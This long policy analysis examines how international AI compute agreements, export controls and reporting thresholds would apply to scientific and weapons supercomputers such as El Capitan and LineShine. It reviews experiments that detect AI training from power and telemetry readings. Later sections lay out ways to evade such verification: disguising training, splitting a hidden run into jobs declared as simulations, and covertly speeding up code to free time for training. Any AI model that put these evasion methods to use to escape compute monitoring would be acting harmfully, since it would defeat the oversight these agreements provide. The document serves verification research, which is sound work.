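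Neither test limits what an American laboratory may install, because export controls apply only to what leaves the country or goes to foreigners. A national laboratory in China gets no exemption, whatever it computes. In April 2021, BIS had already put the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine on its list of restricted buyers, which probably helps explain why the centre turned to a processor of its own.

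### Export controls in late 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had issued in January 2025 but never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to three groups of countries, including the group under a US arms embargo, which contains China. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Neither BIS's summary nor the law firm's list of changes mentions the supercomputer rule, so it appears to remain in force.

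In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI300A, which runs American weapons simulations on El Capitan, meets both limits, so a civilian Chinese buyer could apply for it.

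The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) would still make a large purchase difficult. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers, an independent laboratory must test every consignment, and the recipient must screen remote users.

The November rule deals with companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, or less than 2 percent of El Capitan. The threshold applies to the amount of capacity provided, so computing power rented for a large simulation could exceed it as easily as computing power rented for a training run.

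BIS exempted one use, the commercial recommender systems of online retailers and social media companies, because it considers them less of a threat. Its summary mentions no exception for science. The exemption shows that regulators are willing to excuse computing based on its purpose, but someone then has to verify that customers use their chips for that purpose.

By contrast, in an earlier policy statement from May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that exporters may need a licence for chips used to train AI models if they know the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Its definition of training is broad enough to include training a surrogate model that imitates a weapons code.

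### Reporting thresholds in the United States and the European Union

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on AI computing inside the United States. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal links and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The order did not limit training such models or owning such clusters.

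The order set no bit length for these operations, so how close a machine came to the cluster threshold depended on the number format used. El Capitan reaches 44 percent of the threshold in FP16 and 87 percent in FP8. About 44,000 B200s would reach it in FP16, or about 11,000 in FP4.

The reporting clause applied to companies and "other organizations or entities", which arguably included the contractors that run Oak Ridge and Livermore. It did not name or exempt national laboratories. The trillion-parameter model that Oak Ridge researchers studied in 2023 would have slightly exceeded the threshold for models.

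The order also called for cloud companies to help with enforcement by identifying foreign customers and reporting when those customers trained highly capable models, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper proposed similar records for domestic customers, which might require Oak Ridge to keep records on the partners who pay for time on Lux. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before Lux existed.

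The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. The Act defines these operations as arithmetic on floating-point numbers of any length. Read literally, the definition counts an FP4 operation the same as an FP64 one and excludes INT8 operations.

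Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both exclusions depend on the AI's purpose, not on the laboratory's computer. A research institute's neural network for climate research would be exempt, and so would a surrogate model that France used only for its nuclear weapons. A company that trained a chatbot on a public supercomputer and then sold it would have to comply.

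These exclusions are fairly easy to apply because the Act mainly regulates products. Once a provider offers a model for sale, regulators can see that it is no longer just a research project. A compute agreement, by contrast, would have to detect a prohibited model during training, when its developers may not have told anyone what it is for.

### A draft agreement that includes every supercomputer

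None of these rules caps how much computing power a country may use for AI at home. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a new Coalition Technical Body would monitor chips and training. Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

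The draft lets anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations without approval. Developers must report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and inspectors must approve them. Training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal. Models that already exist when the agreement starts may receive up to 10²³ operations of further training.

The counting rule prevents developers from avoiding these limits by changing the number format. They calculate both the actual number of operations in the format used and the equivalent number of FP16 operations, and the higher figure counts. For example, a laboratory that trains a surrogate model with 6 × 10²¹ operations in FP16 or FP8 stays below the first threshold. In FP32, each operation presumably counts as two because the numbers are twice as long, so the same run would total 1.2 × 10²² and need approval. Scientific users who choose higher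 precision for accuracy would therefore reach the limits sooner.

Ordinary simulations do not count towards the training limits because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whereas a climate or weapons code calculates how pressures and temperatures change. The definition does cover small scientific neural networks as well as language models, and the draft exempts them only if their training uses fewer than 10²² operations or receives special permission.

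The language model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained on Frontier would have needed approval. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²² operations, and the model's repeated layers add more. American and Chinese inspectors would both have had to be present at Oak Ridge and agree in writing. They could have approved only techniques on an official list, but Geiping's experiment was meant to test an unusual design.

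### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

The draft limits hardware as well as training. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s must be kept in a declared facility and monitored continuously. Scher and colleagues chose this size because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming they run in FP8 at half their peak speed.

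One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FP16 operations per second. El Capitan has 44,544 chips that each perform about 981 trillion, so it amounts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,750 times the cluster limit. On the draft's assumptions, it could perform 10²² operations in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in a little over six hours.

The memory limit is even easier to exceed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and three of El Capitan's nodes have 1,536. A university with three such nodes would own a covered cluster, even if it used them only to simulate molecules.

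Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters. Not every past supercomputer would qualify, since Roadrunner would amount to only about six H100-equivalents, though Titan would amount to more than 100. Still, the example makes clear that the draft covers large scientific machines even if they have no accelerators. Scher and colleagues see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they judge a cluster by its capacity and by whether its owner could configure it for AI.

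The draft allows H100-equivalents to be defined by FP16 speed or by TPP, with a TPP of 15,824 counting as one H100-equivalent. The two definitions agree for El Capitan, but LineShine has about 11,000 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and about 20,000 by TPP, because its INT8 units are comparatively fast. Parties would have to settle which definition applies before they could agree on a register or a quota.

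Ranking the machines by FP64 speed would produce a very different order. The table gives peak rates in petaflop/s, excluding El Capitan's FP64 matrix units, and calculates H100-equivalents from FP16 rates. The figures for the planned Solstice assume that it will use B300s.

| Machine | FP64 | Rank in FP64 | FP16 | H100-equivalents | Rank in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,735 | 1 | 10,900 | 11,000 | 3 |
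| El Capitan | 2,731 | 2 | 43,700 | 44,000 | 2 |
| Lux | 317 | 3 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Summit | 200 | 4 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 5 |
| Solstice | 120 | 5 | 225,000 | 228,000 | 1 |

Solstice is the slowest in FP64 and the fastest in FP16. LineShine and Lux have nearly the same FP16 speed, but LineShine is almost nine times as fast in FP64. An agreement that counted only FP64 would therefore restrict simulation more than AI. If it limited each owner to the FP64 speed of 16 H100s, an owner could still have nearly 900 B300s, which match about 2,000 H100s in FP16. Counting low-precision speed suits an AI agreement much better, but the agreement would then also cover scientific machines built from AI chips.

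### The draft's exceptions for science

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues explicitly permits and encourages research in drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general AI capabilities. The clause exempts this research from the draft's ban on certain kinds of AI research, but the computers are still subject to monitoring and the same training limits.

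Article IV lets the Technical Body make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised training run above 10²⁴ operations, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. A neural network for weather forecasting could probably qualify, but either the United States or China could veto the decision, so scientists in other countries would depend on the two states that compete most closely in AI.

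The draft could also slow the growth of scientific computing. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips and lets the two leading states cap chip production at a level that allows for replacements and modest expansion. Laboratories could keep replacing worn-out machines but might no longer get the large speed increases that finer simulation grids require.

Under another clause, parties should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because a mixed site is harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason. Missiles and space rockets are separate objects, but El Capitan uses the same chips to run simulations and to train networks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that separation is not strictly necessary and may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

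Article VII would let the Technical Body restrict how chips run, for example by limiting their memory speed or the links between them. One clause allows limits on numerical precision "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". Inspectors might use this clause to disable low-precision formats on a scientific machine, but that would also stop emulated double precision from working.

### Weapons laboratories under the draft

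The draft does not discuss stockpile simulation, so El Capitan would fall under its general rules. Because the machine exceeds 10,000 H100-equivalents, monitoring would begin on the first day. The United States would have to register its location and chips and update the entry at least every 90 days. The laboratory could keep the machine where it is.

Sensitive sites get some protection, since they may have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognize that armed forces may own large computers unrelated to AI, but they still want proof that nobody uses them for dangerous AI work. El Capitan would be hard to clear on that basis, because Livermore openly plans to train AI assistants on its classified data.

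If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance about a machine, Article VII requires the owner to switch it off. The United States and China could veto the decision. Britain, France, Russia and India also have nuclear weapons but would have no veto unless they joined the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. They would have to accept that a body led by two other nuclear powers could shut down their weapons computers.

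A state that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or permanently disable every cluster above the limit. For the United States, that would include El Capitan and the other large machines that its laboratories use to certify nuclear weapons without testing them.

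## Telling scientific computing from AI by measurement, 2022 to 2026

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a machine to be switched off if inspectors could not get enough assurance about its use. Inspectors could check this most directly by reading the programs and data, but companies would object and weapons laboratories could hardly allow it. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to identify the type of work from physical signs such as power use. They can now recognize neural-network training on Nvidia chips quite reliably, but they have tested very little scientific computing, and only small programs.

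### What an observer can measure

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters for power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and the share of time the chip is busy. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip or accessing a program's data. Many computing centres collect such readings. Purdue University's RCAC logs the power, memory and utilization of every GPU every ten seconds to find people who request GPUs and leave them idle, according to its user guide, *GPU Usage Monitoring*.

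An operator who controls the software could report false values, so a verifier can rely on the counters only if tamper-resistant hardware protects them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) tries to avoid this problem by timing small test calculations and memory accesses, which slow down when a GPU is busy with other work.

A verifier can also install its own instruments. A current probe clamped around a GPU's power cable can take millions of readings per second. A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and protect, but it measures the whole machine and takes perhaps ten readings per second. Neither instrument measures how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this dependence on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*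 (2026).

Network traffic might separate the two kinds of work better. In training, all the chips regularly combine their results, whereas simulation nodes mostly exchange data with their neighbours. None of the experiments described below recorded traffic between nodes.

### Repeating patterns in training and simulation

Training repeats three phases many thousands of times: a forward pass through the network, a backward pass that traces the error back to the weights, and an update of the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update involves little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so the chip draws less power. Inference consists only of forward passes, so it lacks the regular dip in power that the update causes.

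On a large cluster, the chips also pause in every cycle to combine their results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the effect on a building's power supply. Using published measurements, they assumed that the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, that calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of it, and that power drops by about 30 percent during the pause.

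Their detector divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power swings at each frequency. It then looks for a peak that persists from piece to piece, even if its frequency drifts. It found at least 96 percent of the simulated training runs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of recordings in which the main workload was inference. A meter that took two readings per second was enough.

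Simulations also repeat themselves, because every time step runs the same calculations and then exchanges data between nodes. A climate model that covers one simulated year per day in five-minute steps completes about 1.2 steps per second, well within the range the detector searches. In some other simulations, the peak should spread out because the steps vary in length. A sparse solver, for example, might need 50 rounds in one time step and 80 in the next. The chip may also draw fairly steady power while it waits for memory. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found that memory speed limited 81 percent of jobs on one production system.

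Kimpson and colleagues also tested a simulated load that contained no AI but had a cycle shaped like that of training. Three classifiers labelled it as training in practically every recording. Kimpson's team argues that a better classifier wouldn't solve this, because no method that uses only power readings can distinguish two programs that produce the same ones. The team designed the load to resemble training, so the result doesn't show how many real simulations would cause false alarms.

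### Two early studies of university clusters

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster of Nvidia V100s. For each GPU they took one minute of data from seven sensors, covering utilization, memory, temperature and power. They trained classifiers to identify which of 26 neural-network designs was running. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was right 93 percent of the time on data from the middle of a job, but only 82 percent on data from the first minute, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network.

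The sensor readings therefore contain enough information to distinguish between closely related networks. This is a drawback for a monitored company or laboratory, because the readings can still reveal what kind of network it is using even though they contain no code or data. But all 3,430 jobs were deep learning, so the 93 percent figure does not measure how well the sensors separate AI from scientific computing. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications later.

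*Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, covered both scientific computing and AI on two systems at Indiana University. Of the 645 applications identified in GPU jobs from 2022 and 2023, a panel of experts judged that 53 percent belonged to AI projects. The AI applications ran for about 1.16 million hours, against 0.69 million for the others. The experts based their judgments on software records and project descriptions, not on power or memory readings. Such records are informative and easy to collect, but they are reliable only if users are honest. For example, Python programs accounted for more than 99 percent of the AI running time, but users could very easily avoid a rule based on programming language.

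Later work cites both studies as evidence that GPU readings can distinguish AI from other computing. Neither tested this.

### Classifiers trained on examples of both kinds

The largest test so far is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read nine counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight GPUs at a time. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, growth in memory use and the strength of any repeating pattern. A random forest then classified each window as training or not.

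The classifier was right in 98.2 percent of windows. It missed 1.1 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest as training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight Nvidia GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 percent.

A simpler rule, based only on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, would misclassify some inference as training. Of 286 inference set-ups tested on an H100, 101 had a ratio typical of training. A verifier therefore needs to see how the readings change over time.

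The version recommended for practical use works in two stages. The first determines whether a job is AI, mostly from the level of power, memory use and activity. The second uses the shape and rhythm of the readings to separate training from inference. If a chemistry code keeps the matrix units busy and fills the memory, the first stage could mistake it for AI, and the second would then wrongly label it as training or inference.

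Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the supply current of a single H200 with an external probe, so they did not have to trust the chip's counters. They made 930 five-second recordings (510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work) at 10 million readings per second. Their classifier identified 97 percent of recordings correctly, even for language models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The classifier was nearly as accurate with 38,000 readings per second, at 95 percent.

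In both studies, deliberate disguise made training harder to detect, though it generally also slowed the training down.

A classifier that is accurate in one experiment may fail in another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One mislabelled as training every window in which a language model was processing prompts. The other made this mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows but missed one training run completely. An unfamiliar physics code could also be misclassified, since ordinary inference was misclassified on the same model of chip.

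### False alarms at a scientific computing centre

If a centre runs 1,000 scientific jobs a day and a classifier wrongly flags 3 percent of them, about the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, staff would have about 30 false alarms to investigate every day. At two hours per job, this would take seven or eight full-time staff. If ten AI training jobs ran on the same day, the classifier would probably catch all of them, but three-quarters of the flagged jobs would still be scientific.

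The true number could be far from 30, because the measured rate applies to 30-second windows and not to whole jobs. A 12-hour job contains 1,440 windows, and if errors occurred at random, the classifier would flag about 44 of them. A centre would therefore investigate nearly all its long jobs if a single flagged window were enough to trigger an investigation, and almost none if most of a job's windows had to be flagged.

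But errors are unlikely to be random. A code that resembles AI training in one window will probably resemble it for hours, so combining windows won't stop it from being flagged. The number of alarms then depends mainly on which codes the centre runs.

The 3 percent error rate may not apply to scientific codes. It covers inference and non-AI work together, and only 65 of the 537 runs without training were scientific. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on those 65 runs, an error rate of up to about 4.5 percent on similar programs would still be statistically plausible. The uncertainty is larger than that because many runs repeated the same programs, and the whole non-AI group contained fewer than 20 distinct workloads.

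If a few popular codes caused most of the alarms, staff could examine each code once and store its pattern for later comparison. Kimpson tested a similar approach.

### Comparing a job with what the operator declared

Kimpson trained a detection model only on recordings of a chip's supply current during permitted work, when the chip was either idle or running a small language model to answer prompts. The detection model flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of AI training. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. An alarm started when the model flagged at least three of five consecutive time windows.

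The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 complete training episodes that Kimpson had mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work it raised one false alarm. Only about half an hour of that was active inference, so the rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. If every chip in a machine the size of El Capitan raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 5,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips, which Kimpson did not test.

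For scientific work, the main difficulty is that the monitor recognizes only what the operator has declared and the verifier has recorded. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. This was correct, because an alarm indicates undeclared work, not necessarily training. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. With recordings from only one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. Mistakes in preparing the recordings could also make the monitor miss training, so the verifier has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training.

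This approach would suit a weather service that runs the same few programs every day better than it would suit Oak Ridge, where new projects arrive every year and researchers keep changing their codes. Three 15-minute recordings of each of the 645 applications in Indiana would take about 480 hours, which a large centre could manage. The bigger obstacle is that one simulation code can behave very differently depending on the problem, the grid and the number of nodes, and nobody has measured how many recordings it would take to cover these variations.

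### What the experiments left out

The table compares the three experiments that measured both AI and non-AI work on real chips.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in counters | Supply current | Supply current |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to 8 GPUs | One Nvidia H200 | One Nvidia H200 |
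| Non-AI sample | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific | 250 recordings of 25 workloads | 10 runs, 2.4 hours in total |
| Content of that sample | Fourier transforms, n-body simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips | Single operations in a loop, idle chip | Matrix multiplication, memory-heavy operations, periodic test loads |

None of these studies ran a full production code such as E3SM or Livermore's Ares. The scientific samples in Rahman and Tajdari were programs such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which calculate how objects move under the forces they exert on one another. Apart from the idle chip, the non-AI workloads in Gargiulo and Kulp were operations like sorting a list or multiplying a sparse matrix by a list of values. A few, such as layer normalization, are components of neural networks. A production code combines many such operations, moves from one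 physical process to another and periodically stops to save its state. This variety might make it easier to distinguish from training, but a code with short, regular time steps might be harder to distinguish.

The experiments also used only Nvidia chips, whereas Frontier, El Capitan and Lux have AMD accelerators. The physical causes of the training pattern should be the same on AMD's chips, but a verifier would need new counters and new data to train its classifier. The MI300A's total power would also include the power its CPU sections use. LineShine has no GPUs, and none of these classifiers has been tried on a machine like it.

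None of the studies reports a test of emulated double precision, which runs scientific calculations on the matrix units that AI uses. The closest case is Gargiulo and Kulp's loop of INT8 matrix multiplications. An emulated calculation also has to split its inputs and reassemble the results, so its current would rise and fall in a way that a plain loop's does not. CoMet and the magnesium-alloy simulation on Frontier would also be good test cases because they spend much of their time on dense matrix multiplication.

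The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest experiment on real hardware used eight GPUs, whereas large scientific jobs use thousands of nodes, and several may run behind the same meter. The study of a whole data centre relied on simulated power readings.

The samples also contain no jobs that combine simulation with training a surrogate model, though El Capitan can run such jobs. A classifier that detected training in one would be correct even if nearly all the computing had gone into physics. To decide whether the job was allowed, an inspector would need to know how many operations the training used, which power readings measure poorly.

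## Ways to exempt science from a compute agreement

An inspector cannot yet rely on power readings or chip counters to tell whether a large scientific machine is running a simulation or training a neural network. Drafters who want to protect science could still exempt certain sites, chips, number formats or declared jobs, or they could use measurement and accept its errors. They would also have to decide whether to exempt a laboratory only from limits on computing, so that it still has to show what it is doing, or from monitoring as well.

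### The case for an exemption

Weather services run their models several times a day, and a forecast that waits for an inspector's approval soon loses its value. Drug and materials researchers can wait longer, but they change their programs often, and each change could require a new approval. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues encourages such research but would still monitor many of the computers used for it.

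Scientific machines also make up a small part of the world's AI hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. El Capitan's 44,544 chips are about 0.2 percent of that total, so an agreement could exempt a few such machines and still cover nearly all AI capacity.

Stockpile simulation might also be exempted to avoid a return to nuclear testing. If an agreement shut down the computers that help US laboratories certify nuclear weapons without testing them, pressure to test would grow, and other states might follow an American test. This is an inference, because nobody has studied how much computing the laboratories could lose before they stopped certifying. They certified the stockpile for years on machines thousands of times slower than El Capitan, which suggests that they could tolerate a freeze at today's capacity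 more easily than a shutdown.

Ordinary simulations need little protection from training limits, because the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't count them as training. Scientists would mainly want relief from inspections, caps on new chips, and rules on scientific neural networks.

### What an exempt machine could train

El Capitan's FP16 peak is 43.7 exaflop/s. At 40 percent of that, or 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, it would reach the draft's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about 16 hours, less than 0.2 percent of a year. Forty percent is a little optimistic, since Oak Ridge's test of a trillion-weight model on Frontier reached 32 percent. At that rate, the run would still take only 20 hours.

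The table applies the 40 percent rate to several training runs. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two language models released in 2025, come from Scher and colleagues.

| Training run | Operations | Time on all of El Capitan | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft's threshold for approval | 10²² | 10 minutes | 0.002% |
| Draft's upper limit | 10²⁴ | 16 hours | 0.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 days | 0.7% |
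| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 days | 0.9% |
| Reporting threshold in the 2023 US order | 10²⁶ | 66 days | 18% |

A secret run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take 33 days on 2 percent of El Capitan, or about 223 nodes. The whole machine could perform 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for 550 such runs. To prove that El Capitan had no time left for even one, Livermore would have to account for 99.8 percent of the machine's hours, and repairs and failed jobs alone could use up the rest.

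The level of the limit therefore matters a great deal. An exempt laboratory would struggle to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes a fifth of its year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods designed for runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and small gaps in the records matter less at that scale.

Better algorithms would make the same exemption more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, El Capitan could do in about 35 minutes what would take it 16 hours today. Their draft restricts research on better algorithms partly for this reason.

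### Exempting named sites or owners

Drafters could list the exempt laboratories or machines. Inspectors would count the chips in each listed machine and check that the owner added no more. They could do much of this from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles without entering the site. An honest laboratory on the list would lose almost nothing, but a new research centre would have to apply to be added.

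The weakness of exempting listed sites is that nobody checks what happens inside them. AI work already takes place at the laboratories that would probably be listed first, including commercial work on half of Lux. A government could also move an AI developer into a listed site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because it would make verification much harder. Exempting weapons laboratories would give governments a reason to put them there. Inspectors at the gate might notice extra chips coming in but not a finished model going out, since 100 billion weights of one byte each fit on a memory card.

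Nuclear safeguards offer some evidence on how much such gaps matter. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead pursued weapons at secret sites, which those safeguards were not designed to find. Inspectors would know where an exempt computing centre was, but they would know as little about the work inside it as about the work at a secret site.

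### Exempting types of chip

An agreement could instead exempt machines that contain no AI chips. Inspectors would only have to identify and count the processors. Scher and Thiergart propose excluding computers this way to reduce the cost of monitoring. They use the US export-control definition, which would leave most CPUs and most gaming GPUs outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave CPUs out of their analysis, but they say further research should check whether CPUs could be used for violations.

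LineShine, China's supercomputer without accelerators, suggests that such machines could handle large AI training runs. At 40 percent of its peak FP16 speed, it would perform 10²⁴ operations in 2.7 days. This estimate is based on peak speed, and nobody has published a training run of that size on LineShine.

A definition based on a chip's capabilities would work better than one based on its maker's label. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looks for low-precision formats such as FP16 or INT8, matrix units and fast memory, as well as a record of training notable models. LineShine's processor has all three hardware features. An exemption for chips that run FP16 only a few times faster than FP64 would cover LineShine's processor, whose ratio is four to one, even though a large machine built from such chips can still be fast.

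Honest laboratories would lose a lot under a chip rule. El Capitan, Frontier and Lux would not qualify, and nobody sells an equivalent of LineShine's processor on the open market. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could move non-AI work to CPUs or other chips not specialised for AI. That would suit a small program in a commercial data centre but would be much harder for Livermore, which has rewritten its codes for GPUs.

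### Restricting number formats

A laboratory could keep its AI chips if it disabled the number formats that AI uses. Inspectors would have to confirm that every chip had the restriction and that nobody had removed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found limits on precision or operation rates in only two, the draft by Scher and colleagues and the earlier report by Scher and Thiergart.

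Restricting El Capitan to FP64 would hinder large training runs but would not prevent one at the draft's limit. Neural networks can train in FP64, which represents every FP16 number exactly. The MI300A's matrix units run FP64 at one-eighth of their FP16 speed, so the restricted machine would take a little over five days to perform 10²⁴ operations, instead of 16 hours. Training would also need about four times as much memory for each weight, which would slow it further.

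The rule would be far more effective on Nvidia's B300, which is nearly 1,900 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. But it would also disable FP64 emulation, and a B300 is almost useless for simulation without emulation. Laboratories that had bought AI chips would therefore lose the most.

Low precision is also spreading in science for other reasons. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that weather networks lose almost no forecasting skill in 16-bit arithmetic and need far fewer computing resources to run. *Ascend to Science* (2026) explores scientific computing on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and cites work that combines operations on their FP16 units to produce FP32 results. Leaving INT8 available for emulation would protect some of this work, but AI models can use INT8 too.

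### Chips that slow AI and spare science

A more selective chip would run simulations at full speed and slow down only AI. Rahman and Tajdari, who built a classifier for hidden training, suggest that regulators could identify the type of work on each chip and restrict its performance automatically. If the classifier mistook a legitimate simulation for AI, the chip would slow the simulation while it was running. Nobody appears to have built such a chip for science.

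Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, while games ran normally. By May 2022 a mining company had released software that removed the restriction completely. A state that wanted to train AI would have much greater resources than a mining company.

Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that can run finished models but cannot practically train new ones. They expect development and testing to take at least two years, and warn that a capable state might get around the restriction by running the missing operations on other chips. These chips would also be of little use for simulation.

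They consider limits on communication more promising. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

No source reports a test of this on scientific work, so what follows is a rough estimate. Livermore's shocked-tin simulation has 139 billion cells on 2,048 nodes, which would fill 64 such groups. Each group would hold about 2.2 billion cells, with about 10 million on the surface of its block. If each surface cell shares ten 8-byte values, the group must exchange 0.8 gigabytes at every time step. At 5 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text, each exchange would take nearly three minutes.

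Faster links would let the simulation run but would also help training. Training a model with 3.5 billion weights requires sharing at least 7 gigabytes per update in 16-bit numbers, only about nine times as much as the simulation. Training methods that share updates less often would narrow this difference. Communication limits would therefore suit large sets of small simulations, such as studies of uncertain inputs, but not a single simulation running across thousands of nodes.

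### Exempting declared jobs, with logs and quotas

An agreement could exempt individual jobs. A laboratory would declare each job's purpose, program, number of nodes and running time, and it would receive a yearly quota for training neural networks. Research centres already keep much of this information, and India's Cray supercomputer ran under similar controls.

Verifiers would have to check both that the declared jobs were genuine and that nothing else ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared jobs. It leaves open which jobs an agreement should allow.

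Verifiers could test the declarations by rerunning a sample of jobs on a computer that both sides trust. Suppose a laboratory hides the 33-day training run on 2 percent of El Capitan by splitting it into 66 jobs of 12 hours, each declared as a simulation. If verifiers rerun a random 5 percent of all jobs, the chance of picking at least one of the 66 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97 percent. Rerunning every selected job in full would require a machine about a twentieth the size of El Capitan, though a smaller one would do if they reran only parts.

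The laboratory could cheat in a way that such reruns would not reveal. Suppose it declares a real simulation that takes 100 hours on the full machine, but its programmers have secretly made the code 20 percent faster. The simulation finishes in 83 hours with the right results, leaving 17 hours, which is enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Verifiers would have to show that the declared program had kept the chips busy for all 100 hours.

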